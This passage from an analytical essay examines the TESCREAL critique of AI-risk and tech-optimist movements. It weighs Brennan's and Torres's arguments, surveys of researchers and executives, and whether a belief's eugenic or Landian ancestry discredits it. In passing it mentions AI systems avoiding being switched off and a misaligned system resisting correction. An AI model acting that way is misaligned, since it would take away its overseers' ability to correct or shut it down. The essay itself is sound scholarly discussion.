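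Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would think Republicans and Democrats agree on a great deal, such as choosing leaders by voting and applying the same laws to everyone, and "liberal democracy" would be a good name for what they share. Someone who comes across Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's writing is in the same position, and a name for the background assumptions would help.

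Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, and Brennan says this isn't uncommon. The distinction is sound, since an atheist can argue with a priest about whether the Gospels permit divorce without believing the argument's Christian premises.

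Brennan may concede too much, though. It would be hard to argue about whether AI will kill everyone without supposing that machines could match human minds fairly soon. But people can fear AI, or look forward to it, without wanting anyone to settle space. If most people in the debate do want that, they share a goal the debate doesn't require, and Torres is right that they have a common vision of the future, but Brennan doesn't say how many of them want it.

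Brennan also objects to Torres's use of thought experiments. Yudkowsky has argued that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Torres treats such arguments as signs of a dangerous ideology. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely argue about repugnant cases, such as whether to tell the truth to a Nazi who asks about the Jews in your basement, to find out where their principles fail.

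Bostrom's calculations with tiny probabilities belong to a type of argument called *Pascal's mugging*, in which a large enough prize seems to justify almost any sacrifice for a minuscule chance of winning it. According to Brennan, the philosophers who discuss these arguments generally regard them as paradoxes and often try to resolve them. People who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and don't rely on minuscule chances. Brennan knows of no significant group who have reorganised their lives around advanced AI while thinking it a one-in-a-billion possibility.

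Many effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument before it reaches its conclusion. Brennan describes people who worry about AI but deny that a larger population of less happy people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. If these people are typical, one of an effective altruist's beliefs is a poor guide to the rest.

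This is a good defence against the charge that members believe every argument they discuss. It doesn't fully settle the question, because Brennan also grants that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy. The philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found that professional ethicists mostly ignore theirs outside the classroom. A critic would therefore need to find out at what point members stopped following the arguments. Brennan's examples, like Torres's, are selected and may not be representative.

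Brennan is less careful when describing Torres. In one essay Torres called for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan concedes that Torres may have put this more strongly than intended, but then takes it literally, asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care, and attributes to Torres "a complete rejection of technological progress".

Torres gave a different impression to R.U. Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*. *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023) quotes Torres saying that people in Torres's circle are mostly "for good technology, not bad technology", and that this could include advanced devices to help someone who can't walk. Torres also thought that altering inherited genes to prevent horrific diseases could be permissible in some circumstances. Brennan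 accuses Torres of treating the most alarming statement from effective altruists as their whole view, but Brennan has done the same to Torres.

### Cosmists and conspiracies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, objected, "I've never in my life met a cosmist," and added that he was apparently great friends with them.

Habryka knows a great many rationalists, so his remark is decent evidence that they don't call themselves cosmists. It is weaker evidence about what they believe, since a person can hope that intelligent machines will fill the galaxy without having heard of Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Torres could reply that Habryka often meets cosmists without realising it, but then cosmism adds little to the acronym. Brennan calls it a near-synonym for extropianism and suggests dropping it. The seven names appear to refer to seven separate beliefs that go together,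 so the bundle is less impressive if two of them refer to the same belief.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has a more personal reason to dislike the acronym, since he is both a transhumanist and a democratic socialist. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They agree with some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of Silicon Valley's elites. But they argue that Gebru and Torres have lumped together philosophies with incompatible tenets, linked their advocates to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics, and imagined a global network of companies, universities and non-profits promoting this combination. They also argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore.

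Hughes and Sennesh also worry that condemning the whole bundle discourages the left from thinking about the future at all, at a time when it needs to. They were still discussing what is wrong with the acronym in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

The variety they describe is real. Sirius recalls telling the two transhumanists who asked him to start *h+*, around 2007, that he was "a leftist with a libertarian streak". One said he was too, and the other wasn't even sure about the libertarian streak. Sirius says transhumanists in those years mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements, and he didn't often hear about sacrificing present people for trillions of future ones. Torres thought that sounded right, and dated the shift in focus towards the far future to the 2000s, as people in the movement realised how large the future could be.

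Novelists have also combined these ideas differently. A reader replying to Brennan online mentioned Iain M. Banks, a far-left writer whose Culture novels describe a socialist society run by benevolent AIs, where people routinely modify their genes. Elon Musk is a fan of the books, which suggests that readers with very different politics can want much the same technology.

Calling most of Gebru and Torres's argument a "conspiracy theory" is too strong. A conspiracy theorist claims that people are coordinating in secret, but Gebru and Torres mostly rely on public facts about who founded which organisation and who wrote what. People in politics often group others loosely and unflatteringly, which can be unfair but isn't necessarily paranoid.

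The accusation fits better when Torres says believers are hiding something. Torres told Sirius that longtermists know their vision sounds crazy and "do their best to avoid mentioning what their actual goals are publicly". This may be true of some longtermists. But if a critic treats silence as concealment and denial as public relations, nothing a longtermist says in public can count against the attribution.

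Private documents are a better test, and Torres mentions one. Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed after a fraud. According to Torres, Bankman-Fried's brother and another person at FTX discussed in a private document buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive an event that killed up to 99.9% of humanity. Nobody would write that to improve a movement's image, so it is good evidence of what the two of them were willing to consider, though it gives little evidence of what other effective altruists believed.

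The claim that members sympathise with eugenics needs similar care. Another reader discussing Brennan's essay pointed out that a post on the effective altruists' own forum had defended discouraging births with a high risk of genetic disease, adopted the word "eugenics" as a positive label, and received many upvotes. Someone else replied that the post mainly defended things societies already do, such as forbidding incest. The upvotes show that this kind of argument doesn't repel everyone in the movement, but a researcher would have to ask members to learn how many accept it, and in which version.

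### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres has replied that not everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters in TESCREAL is a TESCREAList. Some effective altruists don't care about AGI or longtermism and work only on global poverty or animal welfare, and Torres wouldn't count them as TESCREALists.

This is fair to those people, and a better position than the one Brennan attributes to Torres. But it also changes what the label can explain. If a TESCREAList is by definition someone who wants to create posthumans, we learn nothing from being told that TESCREALists want this. We still need to find out how many effective altruists, and how many of the people who worry about AI, fit the definition.

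If Torres keeps to one definition, researchers can turn it into a questionnaire, so the reply needn't make the label harder to test. Torres suggested some of the wording to Sirius, who had asked how many owners and programmers in Silicon Valley would embrace the whole bundle. Sirius guessed that most were transhumanists and quite a few believed in the Singularity, but that they probably weren't interested in trillions of future people. Torres agreed that many wouldn't use the word "transhumanist", and proposed asking them instead, "Would you support re-engineering the human organism?" Torres expected many to say yes.

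That is a testable prediction, but in the same conversation Torres voiced a "strong suspicion" that these ideas are "the water that these people swim in". Like Torres's later comparison with the roundness of the Earth, this makes the label harder to refute, because people's silence about the ideas no longer counts as evidence against it. Brennan says in a footnote that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies, but they could still hold the beliefs without knowing the names.

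Sirius objected that transhumanists differ a good deal and that he knew Goertzel to be a humanist. Torres agreed, and said the term was supposed to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements, aspects Torres thought had become the most influential. Torres acknowledged that Hughes was a democratic socialist but called his influence minor next to Bostrom's. If the term covers only the worst aspects, Hughes is no longer a counterexample. It is reasonable to ask whether he has less influence than Bostrom, but the answer doesn't help establish what transhumanists believe.

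Torres also told Sirius that other writers had described the same phenomenon under different names. The right-wing writer Richard Hanania calls it the "tech right", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "the mindset". Rushkoff's conversations with technology billionaires are useful evidence about their views. But these names can't all refer to the same group if it includes effective altruists, since most of them lean left.

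Andreessen seems to be the only prominent person who has adopted Torres's label, and in October 2023 Torres couldn't really name anyone else who had. According to Truthdig, Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He may have meant it, or he may have been playfully adopting a critic's insult. His later writing makes it plausible that he holds many of the beliefs it covers.

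Andreessen is also among the best-known opponents of AI risk concern. His profile therefore supports Torres's claim that the TESCREAL bundle extends to AI optimists, but not the idea that people who fear AI are TESCREALists.

Journalists often rely on critics to say what the people they criticise believe. In 2025 Tribune asked, "So what do the real life titans of tech truly believe?", and turned to Torres for the answer. Torres knows the literature well, but tech leaders or the people who work for them would have been more direct sources.

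### Overlap in both directions

Suppose that a town has 400 longtermists and that 380 of them fear an AI catastrophe. Across the whole town, 10,000 people fear one. The share of longtermists who are worried is

380 / 400 = 95%,

while the share of worried people who are longtermists is

380 / 10,000 = 3.8%.

Nearly all the longtermists were afraid of AI, but it would be wrong to call fear of AI a longtermist belief, because the other 9,620 worried people were not longtermists. They might have got the idea from films, their work with computers, or the news.

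The same arithmetic applies to optimists. Suppose 300 founders support effective accelerationism and 285 of them want light regulation of AI, but 5,700 founders in total want it.

| | Longtermists who fear AI | e/acc founders who want light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the movement | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, people who hold the belief | 380 | 285 |
| Everyone who holds the belief | 10,000 | 5,700 |
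| Share of the movement that holds the belief | 95% | 95% |
| Share of believers who are in the movement | 3.8% | 5% |

If a critic found that 95% of e/acc founders opposed strict regulation, the critic would learn something about e/acc but very little about why the other 5,415 founders also opposed it. Those founders may have wanted to avoid the paperwork, as most founders do.

The movements could still matter despite these numbers. If the town has 100,000 people, only 10% of them fear AI, so longtermists are more than nine times as likely to be afraid as the average resident. That strong association needs an explanation. The 380 might also have written the books that frightened everybody else, in which case their importance would be far out of proportion to their 3.8% share. To support that claim about their influence, one would have to find out what the other 9,620 had read.

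Real proportions may be more lopsided. In the *Politico* poll mentioned earlier, 63% of Americans, equivalent to roughly 170 million adults, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If there were 100,000 effective altruists in the United States, a generous guess, and all of them were worried, they would make up about 0.06% of that number. Many of the 170 million probably don't think preventing an AI catastrophe deserves priority, so they don't hold AI risk concern in the full sense. But even if only one in a hundred did, effective altruists would still be a small minority of seriously worried people.

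### What effective altruists and AI researchers say

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has repeatedly surveyed effective altruists about which problems they consider most important. In its 2019 survey, which about 2,500 people answered, global poverty was the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose one broad area, around four in ten chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than chose any other. In several rounds of the survey, the most engaged members have tended to give these risks more weight than less engaged members.

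This evidence is old and the movement has changed since, but it helps explain why people describe effective altruism so differently depending on which members they meet. For example, one reader who replied to Brennan had been an effective altruist in the Washington area for less than two years. The reader found that the description of TESCREALism didn't fit the people they knew, but admitted to having little contact with AI safety or with members in San Francisco.

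People choose whether to take part in the Rethink Priorities surveys, and many hear about them through the movement's own channels, so committed members are probably overrepresented. The questions about causes also don't reveal why people answer as they do. Someone may rank AI first out of concern for future generations or for their own children, and neither reason requires wanting anyone to become posthuman. The surveys therefore support attributing concern about catastrophic risks, but not the whole bundle, to a large part of the movement.

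They do count against the White House memo, whose author writes as if all members had the same unusual priorities. Members disagree about which causes should come first.

Surveys of AI researchers are a better test of whether the worry extends beyond the movement. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical researcher was much less worried than Yudkowsky, with a median estimate of 5% on some versions of the question. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

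Grace and colleagues collected these answers in late 2023, so they are dated. Only about 15% of the people they invited took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has roots in the rationalist community, which might make a sceptic distrust the questions. But even if every researcher who declined to answer thought the risk was zero, more than a thousand published AI researchers still gave a 10% chance of disaster on at least one version of the question, and it's hard to believe that so many of them are cosmists.

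The survey also shows that hope and fear often go together outside Silicon Valley's subcultures. Nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Gebru and Torres interpret this combination as the heaven and hell of a secular religion. But it does not require religious belief, since a surgeon can expect an operation to succeed and still warn of a 5% chance of death.

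A newer survey gives more direct evidence about where the concern comes from. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of ideas from AI safety research. He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Bostrom and others in the movements Torres describes have relied on that idea for years. If most of the concerned experts had got their concern from those movements, more of them would probably know the term.

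The evidence from Field's survey is suggestive rather than decisive, because the sample is small and people can pick up an idea without learning its name. The survey also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with the concepts it asked about. Torres might say that people who spend time with the movements absorb their fears, while Yudkowsky might say that people who understand the arguments find them convincing. Field's results are consistent with both explanations.

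Field's experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and one that saw it as an agent that they might not be able to control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn against exaggerating such divisions. They describe a caricature in which researchers on "AI ethics" care only about present harms such as discrimination, while researchers on "alignment" care only about extinction and take their philosophy from longtermism. They say the two groups overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies.

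Bristow and colleagues also list questions that don't divide people neatly into two camps, such as whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, and whether there is a global race to build the most advanced AI. Their list suggests a way to test whether TESCREAL is a single worldview. If it is, a person's answer to one question, such as whether humans should settle space, should help to predict their answers to others, such as how dangerous AI is. If the answers vary independently, critics have mistaken a loosely connected group of people for one with a shared creed.

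Industry AI optimism combines the belief that AI will greatly benefit humanity with the belief that governments should regulate it lightly. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that many experts accept only one of these beliefs. Of about 1,000 experts surveyed in 2024, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts were also more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. These results show that a person who expects great things from AI may still disagree with Andreessen about what the government should do. Pew found its experts among people who had presented work at AI conferences, so the survey doesn't measure what founders and investors think.

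### What founders and executives say

For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs and compared them with political donors and the general public. Unlike libertarians, most of the entrepreneurs supported redistribution, including higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, though their views on regulation and trade unions were closer to those of Republicans. Only about a quarter wanted government limited to defence and policing.

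The survey results count against calling Silicon Valley libertarian, at least in 2017, when most of the founders answered. They support the narrower claim that founders distrusted regulation more than other Democrats did. Barbrook and Cameron's mixture of hippie and free-market ideas fits the results rather better than plain libertarianism does. But the survey predates ChatGPT and the industry's move towards Trump, and founders who responded may differ from those who didn't.

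*A class for itself?* (Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey, 2021) took an indirect approach to the views of the 100 richest people in technology, as listed by *Forbes*. It used software to count words in the tweets of the 30 who had suitable Twitter accounts, and in statements about their philanthropy. Their tweets expressed a more meritocratic view than those of ordinary American users. They also often promised to make the world a better place, but so did other extremely rich people. A critic who read only the technologists' promises might therefore have mistaken a habit of the very rich for an ideology of Silicon Valley.

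People write tweets for an audience, and a billionaire may pay somebody else to write them. Counting words also misses irony and context, and the study had no tweets from most of the people on its list. It shows only how some of the technology elite presented themselves before the current AI boom, and critics usually want to know more than that.

Héctor Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) is more recent and deals with AI. He began with 19 executives and investors, including the heads of the leading AI companies, and chose the seven who had written most about the subject. He took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025, and labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted excessive trust in technology.

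Pérez-Urbina then gave every text two scores. *Adherence* is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it, and *balance* is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum. In one of his examples, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress and four that overvalue efficiency. This is three and two per thousand words. Sentences about progress count double, so together they earn 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the author's replies to concerns about AI add 2 points for the doctrine, and other sentences earn 5 points against it, then

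adherence = 10 − 5 = 5

balance = 5 / (10 + 5) ≈ 0.33.

A balance of 0 means that a text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means that the two sides are equal.

The executives differed widely. The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but a 2023 speech by Dario Amodei leaned strongly against it, and a 2024 article by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also leaned against it. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme and one-sided, and his manifesto was the only one of the 14 that acknowledged no concerns about technology. Critics who treat the manifesto as the industry's creed are therefore relying on an unusual text.

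Three authors besides Andreessen each wrote one of the texts with the highest adherence scores: Sam Altman, the investor Vinod Khosla and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopian future and described technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. These results, drawn from seven authors rather than a single manifesto, are evidence of a common optimistic vocabulary.

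The writers may not have changed their minds. Altman's score rose sharply between his July 2024 piece for the *Washington Post* and his September 2024 piece for his own website. He may have become more optimistic over the summer, but the change of readership is a more likely explanation. Pérez-Urbina makes this point too, and says that the scores aren't objective measures of anyone's beliefs.

The scoring system also builds in some of the result. An author earns double points for the doctrine by proposing a technical solution and a point by refuting a criticism, even if the solution works and the refutation is correct. Pérez-Urbina found that in 13 of the 14 texts the author acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. He calls pairing risks with technical solutions "particularly insidious". But engineers are likely to propose technical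 solutions to risks whether or not they think technology can solve everything. A comparison with doctors or lawyers writing about their own fields would show how much of the pattern is peculiar to AI executives.

The selection also favours people who publish longer texts. The criteria required at least 750 words and excluded most speeches and all tweets. Twelve of the 19 members of Pérez-Urbina's elite, including Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are missing from the scores because they had published nothing that met the criteria.

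Eighteen of the 19 didn't sign the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training, and he concludes from this that they had diverged from the concern for safety that dominated at the time. But not signing is weak evidence of what someone believed, since only a tiny fraction of the public signed (over 30,000 people, according to Bristow and colleagues). An executive might have left the letter unsigned because she thought the risk was imaginary, because she thought a six-month pause wouldn't reduce it, or because her lawyers told her not to.

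## Does a belief's origin count against it?

After showing that someone holds a belief, critics often explain where it came from. Torres traces AI risk concern through transhumanism to eugenics, and critics of Marc Andreessen trace his optimism to Nick Land. Both histories could be accurate without giving anyone a reason to doubt either belief.

### The genetic fallacy

Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. German researchers were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When other countries considered bans decades later, the tobacco industry readily pointed out that the idea had come from the Nazis. The philosopher Maarten Boudry tells this story in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). The industry's argument fails because overwhelming evidence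 shows that smoking is harmful, and that evidence would exist even if there had never been a Nazi party.

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the "context of discovery", or how someone arrived at a theory, and the "context of justification", or whether there is good reason to accept it. Srinivasan (2019) points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that he seems to have had a personal motive. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book that drew this distinction in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan adds that if Reichenbach was right, this fact about him is of no philosophical interest.

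Boudry thinks that people invoke the genetic fallacy too readily. At a séance with a Ouija board, the participants rest their fingers on a glass, and it spells out messages although nobody feels they are pushing it. Psychologists have found that the participants make tiny muscle movements without noticing. This doesn't strictly rule out ghosts, but the moving glass was the only evidence for them, and now it has another explanation. Boudry concludes that a belief's origin is irrelevant only when there is solid independent evidence for the belief.

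Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Torres treats as a leading TESCREAList, came to much the same view in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Without evidence of that quality, Yudkowsky writes, people should pay attention to where their ideas came from. Someone who learns that a source is unreliable should doubt everything they got from it, but shouldn't assume the opposite is true. He also advises people to be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they later rejected. That rule applies to him, since he took part in the Extropian movement when he was young and later gave up its confidence that the Singularity would go well, but kept its expectation that machines would far surpass people.

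### Processes that ignore the truth

Philosophers have tried to say exactly when a belief's origin discredits it. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) sets out a debunking argument as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth about the matter.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

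A person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin is the simplest case. Wishful thinking and vanity are more common ones.

Critics usually supply less than the first premise requires. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that casts no doubt on relativity. Schechter gives an everyday example in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*. He got hungry, opened the fridge and saw that its bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but his belief about the bulb is sound because hunger only brought him to where he could see it. A debunking argument works only if the off-track process leaves no room for the person's reasons. Kahane discusses a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease known to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease did give Marx these ideas,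 he may later have found good reasons for them, and those reasons may be why he kept believing them.

What causes a belief can also be a good reason to hold it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also good evidence for it. Likewise, "Bengio worries because he talked to people who worry" could describe either peer pressure or learning.

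Srinivasan uses "alethic indifference" for the charge that a belief came from a process that doesn't tend to produce true beliefs. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes made this charge when he said that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. Srinivasan feels its force but doubts that anyone can turn it into a proof. Suppose a critic says she is a feminist only because leftists taught her to be one. She answers that she relies on reflection about women's experiences, aided by feminist theory, and not on what she was taught. The critic replies that she can call this a better method only by assuming that feminism is true. Srinivasan thinks no neutral description of her method could settle the dispute.

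Arguments about AI can stall at the same point. If a critic says that an engineer fears AI only because everyone on LessWrong does, the engineer will reply that she followed the arguments. To decide who is right, we would have to assess how good the arguments are and how she responded to them, even though the critic's account of where her belief came from was meant to make that unnecessary.

The critic faces a further difficulty because their own standards of justification also have a history. Srinivasan gives the example of the principle that knowledge must come from a method that couldn't easily have led to error. Philosophers are much more likely to accept this principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If such accidents of training undermine the beliefs they produce, they also undermine belief in this principle.

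Even so, she thinks genealogy can make people uncomfortable by showing that, to regard their beliefs as knowledge, they must think they had "genealogical luck", meaning that their upbringing or era happened to lead them to the truth. Thinking so is often harmless. William Paley, who argued that living things must have a designer, died before Darwin was born. We can call ourselves luckier than him without arrogance because he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. But a Christian can't expect to convert a Hindu just by presenting more evidence, and in such cases each side can only say that it must be the lucky one.

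The dispute over AI includes questions of both kinds. Experiments can help show whether a system with the wrong goals would resist correction, and people can learn the results whatever their background, but no experiment will show whether it would be good for digital minds to succeed humanity. Kahane argues that debunking matters most for beliefs of this second sort, where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Someone who simply finds it obvious that posthumans would be better than us should therefore be more worried by a eugenic ancestry than someone who thinks AI might kill people. The same goes for anyone who finds it obvious that we should obey the "will of the universe", as Beff Jezos, the founder of e/acc, proposes.

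### What debunking does to a probability

Suppose that you live below a dam and think there is a 10% chance that it has a crack. An engineer inspects it. If there is a crack, she has an 80% chance of reporting one, and if there isn't, she still has a 20% chance of reporting one by mistake. Her report is therefore four times likelier if the dam is cracked. She reports a crack. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that there really is one is

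(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

Then you discover that a rival construction firm paid her to report a crack whatever she found. She would have said the same thing about a sound dam, so her report isn't evidence of a crack, and your estimate should go back to 10%. It shouldn't go any lower, because the payment isn't evidence that the dam is sound.

| What you know about the report | How many times likelier the report is if the dam is cracked | Probability of a crack |
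|---|---|---|
| The engineer is honest | 4 | 31% |
| There is an even chance that the rival firm paid her | 1.5 | 14% |
| The rival firm certainly paid her | 1 | 10% |
| The firm paid her, but an honest second engineer also found a crack | 4 | 31% |
| She reports the opposite of what she finds | 0.25 | 3% |

The probability falls below 10% only in the last case. Jong and Visala discuss this possibility for religious belief in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, where they call such processes "falsehood-tracking". To argue this way about AI, a critic would have to show that transhumanists tend to predict dangers *because* the dangers aren't there. Showing that transhumanists are biased or unpleasant wouldn't be enough.

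The example fits most people fairly well, because they can't inspect AI systems themselves and rely on those who can. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement defends arguments that a belief is likely true because its truth best explains why people hold it. If many AI researchers are worried, perhaps the best explanation is that they have seen something worrying. Klement notes that a different explanation of the belief's origin can defeat such an argument. Timnit Gebru's suggestion that scientists got their fear from the TESCREAL movements is therefore a legitimate reply to someone who says "Geoffrey Hinton is worried, so I am too". It doesn't answer Hinton's own arguments, and if it succeeds, the listener is back to whatever probability they would have given an AI catastrophe before hearing of Hinton.

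The same reasoning applies to industry optimism. A founder who stands to make a billion dollars from AI would praise it whether or not it was going to cure cancer, so we should not count the praise as evidence for or against a cure.

### From eugenics to AI risk concern

A belief's lineage counts against it only if three things are true, and each needs its own evidence. There must be a documented link between the older belief and the newer one. Whatever was objectionable about the older belief must have survived in the newer one. And people's reasons for holding the newer belief must depend on the older one.

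The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented, since Julian Huxley promoted both. The link between transhumanism and AI risk concern is also documented, but it runs through a few people, chiefly Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. The link to effective altruism is weaker. Matthew Adelstein's *Against TESCREALISM* traces that movement to Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, none of whom he considers a eugenicist. He objects that Torres treats eugenics as a virus that infects every movement whose members mingle. By that reasoning, he says, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. He also asks whether everyone who draws on John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the last century, must answer for Rawls's support for eugenics.

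This answer is incomplete, because Gebru and Torres don't rely on descent alone. They also say that the old attitudes survived, and they offer evidence such as the 1996 emails and the proposal to score effective altruists partly by IQ. Eugenics was repugnant because its supporters ranked people by inherited worth and used force to stop those at the bottom from having children. Nobody argues for compulsory sterilisation on the grounds that AI is dangerous, but some of those who worry about AI still rank people by intelligence.

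It may also have influenced the concept of intelligence that AI researchers use. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 Microsoft study of the language model GPT-4, took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics had signed in 1994 to defend research on IQ, including claims about racial differences. When critics pointed this out, the Microsoft group removed the citation. The findings about what GPT-4 could do stayed the same, because none of them had depended on the citation.

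The remaining question is whether AI risk concern depends on its eugenic ancestry. This can be tested, because people with no connection to the TESCREAL movements have had the same worry. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving faster than people and would one day rule them. He proposed destroying every machine immediately. He was partly joking, but he got the idea from reading Darwin. Francis Galton didn't coin the word "eugenics" until twenty years later.

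In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing argued that machines that could learn would soon outstrip us, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener put the problem in a more modern form in *Science* in 1960. If we set a machine going and can't interfere with it, he wrote, we must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener had been thinking about programs that learned to play draughts, and about old stories in which a wish comes true too literally. Neither man's argument involves heredity, posthumans or the settlement of space.

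I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, belongs to both histories. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Singularitarians adopted this argument, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom built on it. A central idea of AI risk concern therefore entered the TESCREAL movements from outside, through wartime codebreaking rather than through Huxley.

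Torres concedes part of this. When Sirius objected that people must have discussed existential risk before, perhaps in connection with nuclear war, Torres agreed that people had discussed extinction and global catastrophe, and said that only the definition in terms of a desirable future was new. So that definition may well have come from transhumanism, but someone can fear extinction without adopting it.

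Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are less clear cases, because by 2023 the TESCREAL movements had been publishing on AI risk for two decades. Hinton has said that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more. He changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do and concluding that digital networks had an advantage over brains, since thousands of copies can share whatever one of them learns. After ChatGPT appeared, Bengio cut his own estimate from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years. The reasons they give are about machines, though people can misjudge their own motives, and both men have since used arguments that Bostrom helped to develop. But they know more about neural networks than Bostrom does, and can judge those arguments for themselves.

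Butler, Turing and Wiener show that a person can reach the central worry without transhumanism, so discrediting transhumanism wouldn't discredit the worry. But they founded no institutes to prevent a catastrophe, and their example doesn't show that today's AI safety movement would exist without transhumanism.

There is another reason to doubt that the lineage can settle anything about AI. In Truthdig, Torres calls the TESCREAL worldview the backdrop to the entire debate between doomers and accelerationists. If so, the same lineage has led some people to think AGI will probably kill everyone and others to think it probably won't. A bad lineage can't count against both predictions, because one of them is right.

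### From Land to Andreessen

The chain of influence from Land to e/acc to Andreessen has only two links, and Jezos and Andreessen confirmed both by crediting their predecessors by name. Critics of an ideology rarely have such good documentation.

Less of Land's objectionable content survived in Andreessen and Jezos. People object most to Land's rejection of democracy, his "hyper-racism" and his readiness to see machines leave humanity behind. Andreessen praises liberal democracies and insists that the machine serves us. Jezos has kept a little more of Land, since he has no particular attachment to biological life. Both men share Land's view of markets as a kind of intelligence, but they could have got that from Hayek, who isn't notorious for it.

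Andreessen's optimism doesn't depend on e/acc, which began only in 2022. He argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 that software was "eating the world" and that this was mostly good news, and in 2020 he published an essay called "It's Time to Build". He could have read Land earlier, since Land had been writing since his time as a philosopher at Warwick in the 1990s. But Andreessen had co-founded the company behind the Netscape web browser at 22, so he already had reason to believe that technology and capital go well together.

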